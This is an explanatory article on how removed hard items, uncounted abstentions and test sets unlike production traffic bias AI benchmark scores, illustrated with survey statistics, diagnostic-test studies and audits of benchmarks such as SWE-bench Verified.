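# Silent Assumptions in AI Evaluation: Removed Hard Cases, Uncounted Abstentions and Test Sets Unlike Production

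## What a test score claims and how missing cases distort it

An AI evaluation gives a system a set of inputs, such as exam questions, programming tasks or customers' messages, and grades its outputs. Each input is a test item, and together they make up the test set. A benchmark is a test set published for others to reuse. The usual result is an accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases counted.

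A system that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 90% on those questions, but few readers care about those particular questions. A company that wants to put the system on its help desk reads the 90% as a forecast for questions that customers have yet to ask. The target population is all the inputs that such a reader wants the score to apply to. The term comes from survey research. In *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, Groves and Couper start their list of what must go right in a survey with a well-defined target population, including its limits in place and time. For the help desk, the target population could be "every message that customers send next year, in any language", while "customer questions" would be too vague.

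NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider universe of similar questions), and notes that evaluators may not make clear which they are measuring. The choice can change the conclusion. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the wider universe, because estimates of generalized accuracy include extra uncertainty about which questions happened to be selected. That uncertainty accounts for chance in drawing the questions, but not for questions left out on purpose. For those, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government evaluators, calls for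 a plain statement of what the test covers and excludes.

### Three assumptions behind a score

A reader who applies a test score to the target population has to assume that removed items and unanswered cases do not matter and that the test inputs resemble the real ones.

If a teacher removes from an exam the four questions that most of the class got wrong, the class average goes up, though no pupil has learned anything. In AI evaluation, removing items before computing the score is called filtering. Test designers sometimes have a good reason to filter, such as a wrong answer key, but removing low-scoring items raises the average whatever the reason.

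A punctuality rate can leave out cancelled trains, because a train that never arrives is never counted as late. Logan writes in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* that, according to the magazine Spiegel, the German railway company Deutsche Bahn tried to improve its figures by cancelling trains that could have run. The company broadly denies this. *Etwa jeder zwölfte Fernzug ganz oder teilweise ausgefallen*, a German news report, puts wholly or partly cancelled long-distance trains at about one in twelve over half a year. In AI evaluation, the counterpart of a cancelled train is a non-answer, a case that yields nothing to grade because the system says it is unsure, refuses, crashes or runs out of time. Coverage is the share of all cases that did get an answer. Which cases go missing depends on the system itself or the company running it.

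A test score may not carry over to real use if the test inputs differ from what users send, just as passing a driving test on quiet, dry streets doesn't show that a learner can drive through a city in the rain. Offline evaluation is testing on a stored set of inputs, outside real use. Production is the system in real use, with whatever its users send. Distribution shift is a difference between the two, either in the inputs or in which answers to them are right. It can happen without anyone choosing it, because users bring their own questions, and both the questions and the right answers change over time.

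### The arithmetic of missing cases

One identity governs both removed items and unanswered cases. Suppose there are N cases and K of them stay in the count, so that the share kept is k = K/N. The number of correct answers is the accuracy on the kept cases times K, plus the accuracy on the missing cases times N − K. Dividing by N gives

all-item accuracy = k × (accuracy on kept cases) + (1 − k) × (accuracy on missing cases)

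Say a designer keeps 80% of the items and the system scores 90% on them, while on the removed 20% it would have scored 40%. Then 0.8 × 90% is 72%, 0.2 × 40% is 8%, and the all-item accuracy is 80%. The published 90% is ten points too high. Rearranging the identity shows where the ten points come from:

accuracy on kept cases − all-item accuracy = (1 − k) × (accuracy on kept cases − accuracy on missing cases)

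or 0.2 × 50 points. The error is a product, so it takes both a sizeable missing share and a real difference between the two groups to do much damage.

Survey statisticians have the same formula, with people who do not respond in place of missing items. Groves and Couper work it through for a made-up survey of what households spend on clothing in a quarter:

| Share not responding | Mean, respondents | Mean, nonrespondents | Mean, whole sample | Error of the respondents' mean |
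|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $201 | $228 | $202 | −$1.35 |
| 5% | $201 | $501 | $216 | −$15.00 |
| 40% | $201 | $228 | $212 | −$10.80 |
| 40% | $201 | $501 | $321 | −$120.00 |

Losing 5% of the sample causes more bias in the second row than losing 40% does in the third. Groves and Couper calculate that a researcher would have to track down 20,408 nonrespondents to detect the bias in the first row, but only seven to detect it in the last. An evaluator who still has the removed items can therefore expose a large error by grading even a small random sample of them, and any error that sample misses is probably small.

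When a system declines to answer, "accuracy on missing cases" can mean either what it would have scored if forced to answer or what it delivered, which is no correct answers. This reference uses the second meaning, so all-item accuracy is correct answers divided by all cases, and the identity reduces to coverage × accuracy when answering. If the system had declined the missing 20% of cases in the example, its all-item accuracy would be 72%. (Whether a declined case deserves the same zero as a wrong answer is a question for the scoring rule.) In *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues reworked data on a CT scan for bladder cancer. The scan gave a clear result for 85% of patients and was right for 99% of those, so it was right for 84% of all patients (0.85 × 0.99). The 99% figure leaves out the 111 people without a clear result, who would still have needed another examination.

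Comparisons between systems are somewhat more robust, provided every system is tested on the same kept items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, applies the identity to the gap between two models and derives a break-even point, equal to the gap on the kept items divided by the share excluded. If system A leads system B by 2 points on the kept items and 20% of the items were excluded, the order on the full set flips only if A's lead is more than 10 points worse on the excluded items, which means B leads there by more than 8. If 80% were excluded, a half-point lead for B on those items erases A's overall lead. Li audited ten benchmarks from recommendation, document retrieval and the prediction of missing links in networks. In the seven whose full population was still available, benchmark construction had left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units.

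That protection disappears when the missing cases are the ones each system declines to answer. Suppose two copies of one system can each get 80% of all items right. The first answers every item, while the second declines the fifth of the items it is worst at and scores 90% on the rest. The second copy's score is ten points higher, although both copies have the same ability.

### Missing by chance and missing because hard

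If a network fault deletes one answer in five at random, the lost cases are on average as hard as the surviving ones. The difference in the identity is then close to zero, so the loss makes the score slightly less precise but does not bias it. Random sampling works for the same reason. An evaluator can draw 1,000 messages at random from a million and leave out the other 999,000 without biasing the score.

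*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the categories that grew out of that work, using a weighing scale as its example. If the scale loses readings by chance when its batteries run flat, the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). If it fails more often on soft surfaces than on hard ones, the data are missing at random (MAR), and an analyst who recorded the surface can correct the average by comparing like with like. The name is misleading, because the losses are random only within each recorded group. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the data are missing not at random (MNAR). The average is then too low, and the analyst can't detect this from the surviving readings alone.

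The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) gives a survey example of each of the two harder situations. Women answered an American survey on adult education more readily than men, and weighting the answers by sex solved the problem. People who volunteer also answer surveys more readily, so surveys overstate volunteering. Weighting by demographic group does not correct this, because the trait under study itself affects who responds, and volunteers are more likely to respond within every group.

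Both patterns also occur in medical testing. Shinkins and colleagues describe a bladder-cancer study in which five of 747 scans failed for technical reasons. The researchers excluded those scans after finding that the failures were unrelated to disease. In a heart ultrasound study, however, the weight of a calcified valve was related to whether doctors could read the image, so excluding the unreadable images would have changed the mix of patients.

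With AI systems, it is safer to assume that cases are missing because they are hard than to assume they are missing by chance. A system designed to decline when unsure will decline hard cases, time limits cut off long problems more often than short ones, and a designer who removes questions that annotators disagreed on removes many of the ambiguous ones. Cases lost to a dropped connection may well be missing by chance, but an evaluator who assumes this should check that they resemble the remaining cases, at least in length and topic. Even if they do, they may still differ in ways that nobody recorded.

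The share of missing cases does not by itself determine how biased a score is. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. In one comparison, a five-day survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one that reached 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 questions. An evaluator can always try out different values for accuracy on the missing cases. Suppose 80% of the items are kept and the system gets 90% of those right. Its accuracy on all items is then 72% if it would fail every missing case and 92% if it would get them all right. Reporting 90% for the whole population assumes a value near the top of that range.

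The identity also allows errors that lower the score, as happens when easy items are removed. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, was built by dropping questions that more than half of a panel of eight models had answered correctly and then reviewing the rest. Li looked at how other models did on the original questions that remained. Thirty-one models that scored below 40% on the full original exam scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on these questions, where random guessing gets 25%. Such a test may be excellent for telling strong models apart, but its score is too low as an estimate for the original exam, and weaker models become hard to distinguish from random guessing or from one another.

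### Distribution shift as wrong weights

Missing cases are the extreme form of a more general mistake, which is testing on a different mix of inputs from the one in production. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each kind of input, weighted by each kind's share of the total. A test score uses the shares in the test set, while production accuracy depends on the shares in real traffic. If a system gets 90% of routine inputs and 40% of hard ones right, and a fifth of production inputs are hard, its production accuracy is 80%. A test set with no hard items would give 90%, as in the filtering example. A test set with 5% hard items would give 87.5%, because it includes hard inputs but gives them only a quarter of their production weight. If hard inputs later grow to two fifths of traffic, production accuracy drops to 70% without any change in the system.

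An evaluator who knows how common each kind of case is in production can correct for this by weighting each kind by its share. Without those shares, a score on a mixed test set has no clear meaning. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of software that labels sentences expressing grievances, fixes its population of sentences before any scoring. It then draws one sample at random, one from sentences that a word list scores high, and one from sentences that the list scores low. According to the study, a pooled score over an arbitrary mixture of the last two samples "estimates no well-defined quantity". Scores on many test sets that combine easy and hard cases have the same problem.

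Samples of real traffic can also give cases the wrong weights. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, point out that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint or a flag. They tested the effect on a set of conversations in which users had rated every response, drawing samples that included rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others. Such a sample makes the system look worse than it is. Grading more conversations made the wrong estimate look more certain without removing the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

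Reweighting has two limits. It cannot help with a kind of input that the test lacks, since there is no accuracy to weight. It also assumes that accuracy on each kind of input is the same in the test as in production, which may be false. If a tax rate changes, an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong. Inputs with the same label can also be harder in real use. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a language model that helps decide whether a string in a programmer's code is a leaked password or key. In real code, the string may sit beside other values that look more like secrets, and the model may assess the wrong one. A test example with only one candidate cannot reveal this error. The team cut false alarms by 95% on its offline dataset and treated that as a reason to run an experiment in production, where the figure might not hold.

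How well an evaluator can correct these errors depends a good deal on who made the selection. Items that a designer removed usually still exist, and whoever holds them can run the system on them to find the unknown term. Cases that the system declined are in its logs, if it has any, but the next version will decline different ones, so an old coverage figure is weak evidence about a new release. Inputs that users will send next year do not exist yet, so an evaluator can only estimate how the system will perform on them and check the estimate once they arrive.

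## How removing difficult items changes a score

Test designers delete blurred photographs, comments that annotators disagreed about, borderline patient cases, and questions that a model may have seen in training. Few of them intend to remove hard items, but each reason for deletion is related to difficulty, so the deletions change the score.

### Choosing clear-cut cases

Medicine has the longest record of this problem. A quick way to assess a diagnostic test is to gather people who certainly have a disease and people who certainly don't, and count how often the test classifies them correctly. In a clinic, though, doctors order the test for patients they are unsure about. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter of UCSF course material, explains that studies which sample the two groups separately tend to pick people whose status is clearer than in practice.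 Advanced disease is easier to detect than early disease, and healthy volunteers seldom have the other conditions that cause false alarms, so these studies find fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms. Epidemiologists call this spectrum bias.

Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in 1978 that a diagnostic test will seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless it is evaluated on a broad enough spectrum of patients. They thought better study design might have prevented the early optimism and later disillusionment over two tests of the time, including one for the cancer marker carcinoembryonic antigen. Lijmer, Mol and colleagues reviewed 184 studies of 218 tests in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (1999) and found that studies of unrepresentative patients tended to overstate accuracy.

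The usual measure in this work is the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds of a positive result among the healthy. A test that is right for 80% of each group has a ratio of 16. In a set of 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses, the studies that compared severe cases with healthy people reported ratios 4.9 times as high as studies without that design flaw. For the 80% test, that is equivalent to raising both figures to about 90%. The 4.9 is a rough estimate (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 37.3) because only five studies used this design. The overstatement was large for a test for one class of bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse.

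The evidence is firmer for a milder form of selection. Some studies do not enrol every eligible patient in order of arrival, so researchers can pass over complicated cases. In the same 487 studies, enrolling patients this way raised the ratio by a factor of 1.5 (interval 1.0 to 2.1), enough to turn 80% into about 83%. Selection can also lower the ratio. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had ratios half as high as studies that chose patients by symptoms, possibly because doctors skip the test when someone is obviously ill or obviously well, which removes the clear-cut cases.

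People evaluating AI can easily copy the same design by accident. For example, if a test set for a fraud detector combines confirmed frauds with payments nobody questioned, it contains none of the payments an investigator would hesitate over.

### Dropping items on which annotators disagree

In machine learning, an item that people label differently is the closest equivalent to a borderline patient. Several annotators label each comment or image, and the designer keeps only the items they agree on. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, object that this "removes the most challenging items" and hides opinions that users still hold, even though the deployed system will still receive similar items.

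Their review of earlier datasets shows how much such a filter can remove. In one dataset of 24,000 tweets labeled for hate speech, a majority of annotators called only 5% of the tweets hateful, and the vote was unanimous for only 1.3%. Requiring unanimity would therefore delete about three quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful, even though the dataset's agreement score was 92%. A system tested on the remaining tweets would face mainly blatant examples of hate speech. In another dataset, annotators judged whether reported events were real and were unanimous on just 2% of them.

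Gordon and colleagues did not measure deletion itself. They measured the effect of a milder practice, which is to keep disputed items but merge the votes into one majority label, so that the minority view disappears from the grading. Their main dataset holds 1.8 million online comments, each rated toxic or not toxic by four to ten people. Some raters saw the same comment twice, and this let the researchers separate lasting differences of opinion from slips. If a rater departs from their own usual answer with probability p, two ratings by that person differ with probability 2p(1 − p). In one band of disputed comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 17.6%. For a label with two values, the corrected share of people who hold a view is

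corrected share = (observed share − p) / (1 − 2p)

A comment that six of ten raters called toxic comes out at about 65% after the correction. The disagreement shrinks but is still there.

The researchers then graded a popular toxicity classifier against each person's corrected label. Its ROC AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, fell from 0.973 against the merged labels to 0.726. Guessing gives 0.5. A hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer reached only 0.734, so almost all of the loss came from people disagreeing with one another rather than from the classifier's mistakes. Large language models have since overtaken this type of classifier, but the 0.734 limit comes from the labels, so it also applies to a current model graded on them.

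The effect of disagreement depends on the task. After the correction, always giving the majority's answer would match 99.7% of individual judgments about which meaning of a word a sentence uses, 91.1% about what a small photograph shows, 79.5% about adult content on web pages, and 62.6% about the credibility of articles. Removing items with low agreement would hardly change the word-meaning test set but would remove a large part of the article-credibility one.

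In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They recorded what share of annotators accepted each new image as an example of its class, and used these shares to build versions of the test set with different levels of agreement. On a version that matched the original set's level of agreement, models scored 11 to 14 points lower than on the original. On a version made of the images that annotators accepted most readily, the same models scored slightly higher than on the original. Anyone who assembles a test set makes a similar choice about which items to include, often without recording it.

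### Dropping poor-quality inputs

Removing blurred scans, garbled recordings and half-finished messages can bias a score, even though it looks like careful cleaning. In radiology, Begg and McNeil (1988) list the omission of uninterpretable tests among the sources of bias in studies of accuracy. Fewer than half of the 487 diagnostic studies gave any information about uninterpretable results, too few to estimate the size of that bias. But the heart ultrasound study that Shinkins and colleagues describe shows that poor scan quality and disease can occur together.

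*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can tell which fictional character or real speaker a line of dialogue belongs to. It excludes replies shorter than 25 tokens (words or pieces of words), because a reply such as "Exactly." gives a reader almost nothing to go on. This is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but the score doesn't cover these short replies, which are common in real conversations.

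Whether this filter is harmless depends on how the product handles bad inputs after release. If it rejects blurred photographs and prompts the user to take sharper ones, its accuracy only needs to cover the photographs it accepts, as long as someone also counts the rejections. If it gives an answer anyway, the blurred photographs are part of the target population and belong in the test.

### Removing items that may be in the training data

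A model whose training data included the test questions can recall answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this contamination. An outside evaluator usually can't see the training data, so a common remedy is to run a detector that judges from the model's behaviour whether a question looks familiar, and to drop the questions it flags. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, work out what an imperfect detector does to the score. Let a be the share of items that leaked, m the share of leaked items that the detector misses, and f the share of clean items that it removes by mistake. If the model's accuracy is C on clean items and L on leaked ones, then

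score after filtering = [(1 − a)(1 − f)C + amL] / [(1 − a)(1 − f) + am]

The table applies the formula with C = 50% and L = 90%, the values Chai and colleagues use in their simulations, and with f = 10% and m = 14%, roughly what they measured for a strong detector. With an ideal filter, every row would show 50%.

| Share of items leaked | Score without filter | Score after filtering | Items left |
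|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 50.7% | 82% |
| 30% | 62% | 52.5% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 55.4% | 52% |
| 80% | 82% | 65.3% | 29% |

Chai and colleagues conclude that filtering cannot eliminate the inflation. That is true on these numbers, but filtering still removes most of the inflation unless more than half of the benchmark has leaked. They cite leakage estimates of 1% to 45% for six popular benchmarks.

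The formula assumes, as Chai and colleagues state, that the items the detector keeps are typical of their group. This may not hold, because a detector flags text that looks familiar to the model. A clean question about a well-known fact, in standard wording, may look familiar and is probably also easy. Suppose the model would have got 90% of the wrongly removed questions right. Its accuracy on the remaining clean ones is then (50% − 0.1 × 90%) / 0.9, or 45.6%, so the filter makes the model look worse than it is. The two errors can partly cancel, but an evaluator cannot know whether they do. A detector also flags different questions for different models, so each model is tested on a different set of items, and comparisons lose the protection of a shared set.

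Training on leaked test questions also raises a model's scores on questions that did not leak. Chai and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on data that included items from the exam benchmark MMLU, each repeated three times. Its accuracy on those items was 92.1%, against 57.6% for a copy trained without them. On paraphrases of the items it was 90.1% against 56.5%, and on other MMLU questions that were not in its training data, 66.9% against 54.9%. Removing every copied question from the test would not remove that last gain of 12 points.

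Their own proposal keeps every item and slightly alters the model's internal representation of each question, to make the model behave more like an earlier, less contaminated version. This requires access to the model's internals, and in the Llama example it reduced the 92.1% only to 74.1%. Newly written questions avoid the problem for a while. An evaluator without new questions can at least publish the score with and without the suspected items, and say how many there were.

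### Keeping only the items that models find hard

Many language-model benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, now leave out easy items rather than hard ones, because a test can't separate strong models if they all get nearly everything right.

After removing short replies, Zhou and colleagues ran a strong model, Qwen-max, on questions about who was speaking in a dialogue and discarded each one where it put more than half of its confidence on the right speaker. The two steps cut over 110,000 items to 28,565. Qwen-max then scored 36.1% on the remainder, where most questions offered four candidates. It would have correctly answered every question that the confidence rule removed, so its accuracy on the original pool could have been as high as 83%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 68.8% on the remainder. Zhou and colleagues conclude that language models are not yet "human enough" to judge role-play.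 In support, they report that volunteers scored 90.8% on 50 questions that another model had got confidently wrong, which is good evidence that people can solve items on which models fail. Neither that result nor the 68.8% shows how often a model would misidentify the speaker in ordinary dialogue.

Parikh and García del Castillo y López (2026), in *ARCH-B*, published enough detail to estimate how much their filter lowered scores. Their benchmark asks models to recognize the same building across photographs, floor plans and other drawings. They generated 2,200 four-choice questions, ran four models on them, and kept the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. The four models averaged 36% on those questions. At least three models answered each discarded question correctly, so the average on all 2,200 must have been between 57% and 71%. The filter therefore lowered the average by at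 least 20 points, before two researchers reviewed the remaining questions and chose the final 354. The original 2,200 were already harder than questions with randomly chosen wrong options, because the generator picked wrong options that looked like the right one.

Questions that were hard for the screening models were also hard for other models. The other models scored 28.65% on questions that all four screening models had missed, 41.38% on those that one had answered correctly, and 59.02% on those that two had. But some questions had evidently qualified as hard because of bad luck in the screening run or the way they were posed in it. The four screening models gave a total of 565 correct answers to the final 354 questions in that run, while three of them gave 645 in the later evaluation.

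Selecting for difficult items can even push a capable system's score below chance. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI judges prefer the better of two answers. Its selection of 1,147 pairs favours those with demanding instructions, faulty reasoning, or a worse answer that is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 40.2% of pairs, while random guessing would get 50%. It could still beat chance on everyday answers. A slight bias towards longer answers may do little harm on ordinary pairs, but this test concentrates the pairs where that bias leads to the wrong choice.

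Scores on hard-only tests are useful for ranking systems and finding weaknesses. On ARCH-B, 25 models scored from 10.45% to 83.90%, and Parikh and García del Castillo y López describe the benchmark as a "stress test" rather than a general measure of architectural intelligence. The rankings still need some care, because the filter handicaps whichever model did the screening. Qwen-max came second to last of the 19 entries in PersonaEval's main results, partly because Zhou and colleagues had removed the questions it was most confident about. They acknowledge that the set is best regarded as hard cases for the Qwen family and models of similar ability, and recommend screening with several different models.

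Keeping only the hard questions also raises the share that have a wrong answer in the key. Suppose 2% of the original 110,000 dialogue questions had the wrong speaker marked as correct. A good model would rarely be confident in those wrong answers, so the filter could keep nearly all 2,200 of these questions, which would then make up almost 8% of the final test. Such errors are a real possibility, since one example that Zhou and colleagues print marks Tywin Lannister as the right answer while their own explanation argues for his son Tyrion.

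### When an item has no agreed answer

Designers have a serious argument for dropping disputed items. If ten competent annotators split five to five on whether a comment is toxic, marking the system right or wrong is arbitrary, and the item adds only noise to the score. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Gordon and colleagues found that the majority's answer on article credibility agreed with only 49.1% of the raw judgments, compared with 62.6% after they allowed for inconsistent raters. An evaluator who keeps every item and takes every label at face value will therefore understate a system's performance.

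Disagreement about an item is a good reason not to grade it against a single answer, but a weaker reason to delete it, because the platform still has to do something with the comment. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021) argues that evaluation should take the disagreement into account. There are two main ways to do that. One is to ask the system to predict how people's answers will divide and measure how close it comes. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a prediction of 60% gets a perfect score. But Gordon and colleagues point out that a platform must either remove the comment or leave it up, and a perfect score for prediction doesn't show how many users will object to that decision. They prefer the second way, which is to credit each decision with the share of people who agree with it. Removing that comment earns 0.6 and leaving it up earns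 0.4. Since no system can earn more than 0.6 on it, readers need to know the maximum possible score to interpret a system's result.

Both methods need several labels for each item, from people who resemble the users. The correction for careless raters is only partial. When Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that the same people had rated at least three times, it closed 27% of the gap between the uncorrected accuracy and the reference value. A vote also can't settle every question. If two radiologists out of ten see a tumour and a biopsy confirms it, the system should get credit for agreeing with those two.

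An evaluator with too few labels for any of this can still report disputed items separately, which takes little extra work and loses no information. For example, they might report that a moderation system was correct on 96% of the 700 comments where annotators agreed. On the 300 where annotators disagreed, an average of 58% of them shared the system's verdict, and the highest possible average was 64%. A reader who expects more disputed comments on their own platform can reweight the two figures, which they couldn't do with a single score on the 700.

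## Telling broken items from hard ones

A test item is broken if a fault in the question, the label or the grader can make a correct answer fail or a wrong answer pass. Evaluators have to repair or remove such items. A hard item is sound, but few systems solve it. Broken and hard items look the same in a table of results, so someone who searches the failures for broken items can easily throw out hard ones too. The coding benchmark SWE-bench is the best-documented case, because several groups have audited it and published their numbers.

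### How reviewers cut 1,699 coding problems to 500

SWE-bench holds 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The system under test receives a project's code and the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request), and writes a patch, or code change, to resolve it. The patch must then pass two sets of tests that are not shown to the system. Tests in the first set failed before the project's developers fixed the issue and passed afterwards. Tests in the second set passed both before and after the fix, and check whether the patch breaks something else.

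The developers wrote these tests to check only their own fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the library scikit-learn, where a user reported that the software ignored a setting. The hidden test requires a warning message with the exact wording the developers chose in a discussion that the system can't access, so a good patch would almost certainly fail.

OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% overall. From the remaining tasks, it included as many of the long ones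 as it could and chose the rest at random to create the 500-task SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in this new benchmark, up from 16% on the original.

### How much of the rise came from easier tasks

The reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024), which introduced a related benchmark, lists the shares before and after the review. The last column is calculated from those shares.

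| Estimated time to fix | Share of the 1,699 reviewed | Share of the 500 in Verified | Reviewed tasks that reached Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 24.5% | 38.8% | 194 of about 416 (47%) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 53.3% | 52.2% | 261 of about 906 (29%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19.4% | 8.4% | 42 of about 330 (13%) |
| Over 4 hours | 2.8% | 0.6% | 3 of about 48 (6%) |

Since OpenAI kept long tasks wherever possible, nearly all the missing ones must have failed the review. Long tasks may well have more faults, because they leave more details unspecified. But the reviewers were not necessarily experts in these projects, and they had more to misunderstand in a long task. A task was removed if even one of its three reviewers doubted it.

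To estimate what the easier mix did to the score, one needs a system's solve rate in each time band. GPT OSS 120B, an open model, is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-4o, because it scored 33.6% in the runs behind Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a public leaderboard. From the shortest band to the longest, it solved 46%, 28%, 14% and 0%. Weighting those rates by the original mix gives

0.245 × 46% + 0.533 × 28% + 0.194 × 14% + 0.028 × 0% = 28.9%

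so the easier mix is worth almost 5 points. Starting instead from GPT-4o's 16% on the original benchmark, and scaling the four rates down to match, gives a little under 3 points. If GPT-4o had a similar profile, then, 3 to 5 of the 17 points came from the larger share of short tasks. The other 12 to 15 came from higher solve rates within each band.

OpenAI also saw solve rates rise within the difficulty bands, and argued that removing impossible tasks should have this effect, while a shift towards easy tasks would leave those rates unchanged. The argument is good, but the bands don't capture every kind of difficulty. OpenAI told reviewers to rate a hopelessly vague issue as if someone had clarified it. A confusing bug report with a ten-minute fix therefore counts as a short task, even if the hard part is working out what the user wants. Removing such tasks raises the solve rate within the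 band whether they were impossible or just confusing. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the review dropped loosely scoped issues that an engineer with more context might have solved. A more reliable test environment, which OpenAI helped build for the new release, may also have raised solve rates.

The identity for missing cases gives a rough idea of what the filter removed. If GPT-4o solved 16% of all tasks and 33.2% of the 31.7% that the filter kept, it must have solved about 8% of the removed ones, or roughly 90 of 1,160. Some of those passes may be undeserved, but the filter probably removed a fair number of solvable tasks, and OpenAI itself calls it "likely to be overzealous". As an estimate for GitHub issues in general, 16% is too low and 33.2% is too high. The higher figure is a fair estimate for clearly described bugs, most of which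 an engineer could fix within an hour.

### What later audits found

Some of the reviewed tasks still had faults. In June 2025, Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks in Verified that none of five leading submissions had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a more thorough audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common fault was tests that accept only one implementation. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that names the function differently fails at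 once. In other tasks, the tests cover features missing from the description. One task's tests check three bug fixes, but its description mentions only one.

The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks, so the 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks in several programming languages, but soon withdrew that advice. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter that read the tasks and the models' attempts flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. That could be too low, because nobody closely examined the other 445 tasks. It could also be too high,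 because engineers who know that every task they review was flagged may be inclined to agree.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided both problems by examining every task without looking at results. They gave two AI models each task's description and tests, and counted the task as flawed if both models answered that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks whose status was already known, the models caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though most of these tasks of known status were clear-cut. The models flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. Within Verified, the rate rose from 13% for the shortest tasks to 58% for those longer than an hour, which supports the view that long tasks really have more faults. The judging, including the validation, cost $94.

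### Why auditing only the failures raises a score

Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks. An auditor reviews the 100 failures, finds 60 of them flawed and removes them, which raises the score from 80% to 90.9%. Removing failures can only raise the score, because it shrinks the total and leaves the number of passes unchanged. If the auditor also reviews the passes, finds 40 wrong patches that passed only because the tests were weak, and counts them as failures, the score is 81.8%. The last two rows of the table show two other ways to handle the same findings.

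| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave everything as it is | 400/500 | 80.0% |
| Remove the 60 flawed tasks among the failures | 400/440 | 90.9% |
| Also count the 40 wrong patches as failures | 360/440 | 81.8% |
| Remove the tasks behind those 40 patches instead | 360/400 | 90.0% |
| Repair the tests on all 100 tasks, after which 35 of the 60 failures pass | 395/500 | 79.0% |

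Removing the 40 tasks is a mistake if their descriptions are sound, because the system did fail them and stronger tests can show it. Repairing the tests takes more work than deleting the tasks, but it keeps all 500 tasks in the count.

Weak tests let through enough wrong patches to affect scores. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches from three systems that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed for their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had an AI model write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each patch and the developers' fix, and inspected a sample of the differences by hand. They concluded that undetected wrong patches had raised scores by about 6 points.

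In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had AI models write deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, which came from 30 leading systems. The top-ranked system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were unfairly tied to the developers' own solution. The average score fell by 11.2 points when those tasks were excluded and by 14.6 points when their tests were corrected.

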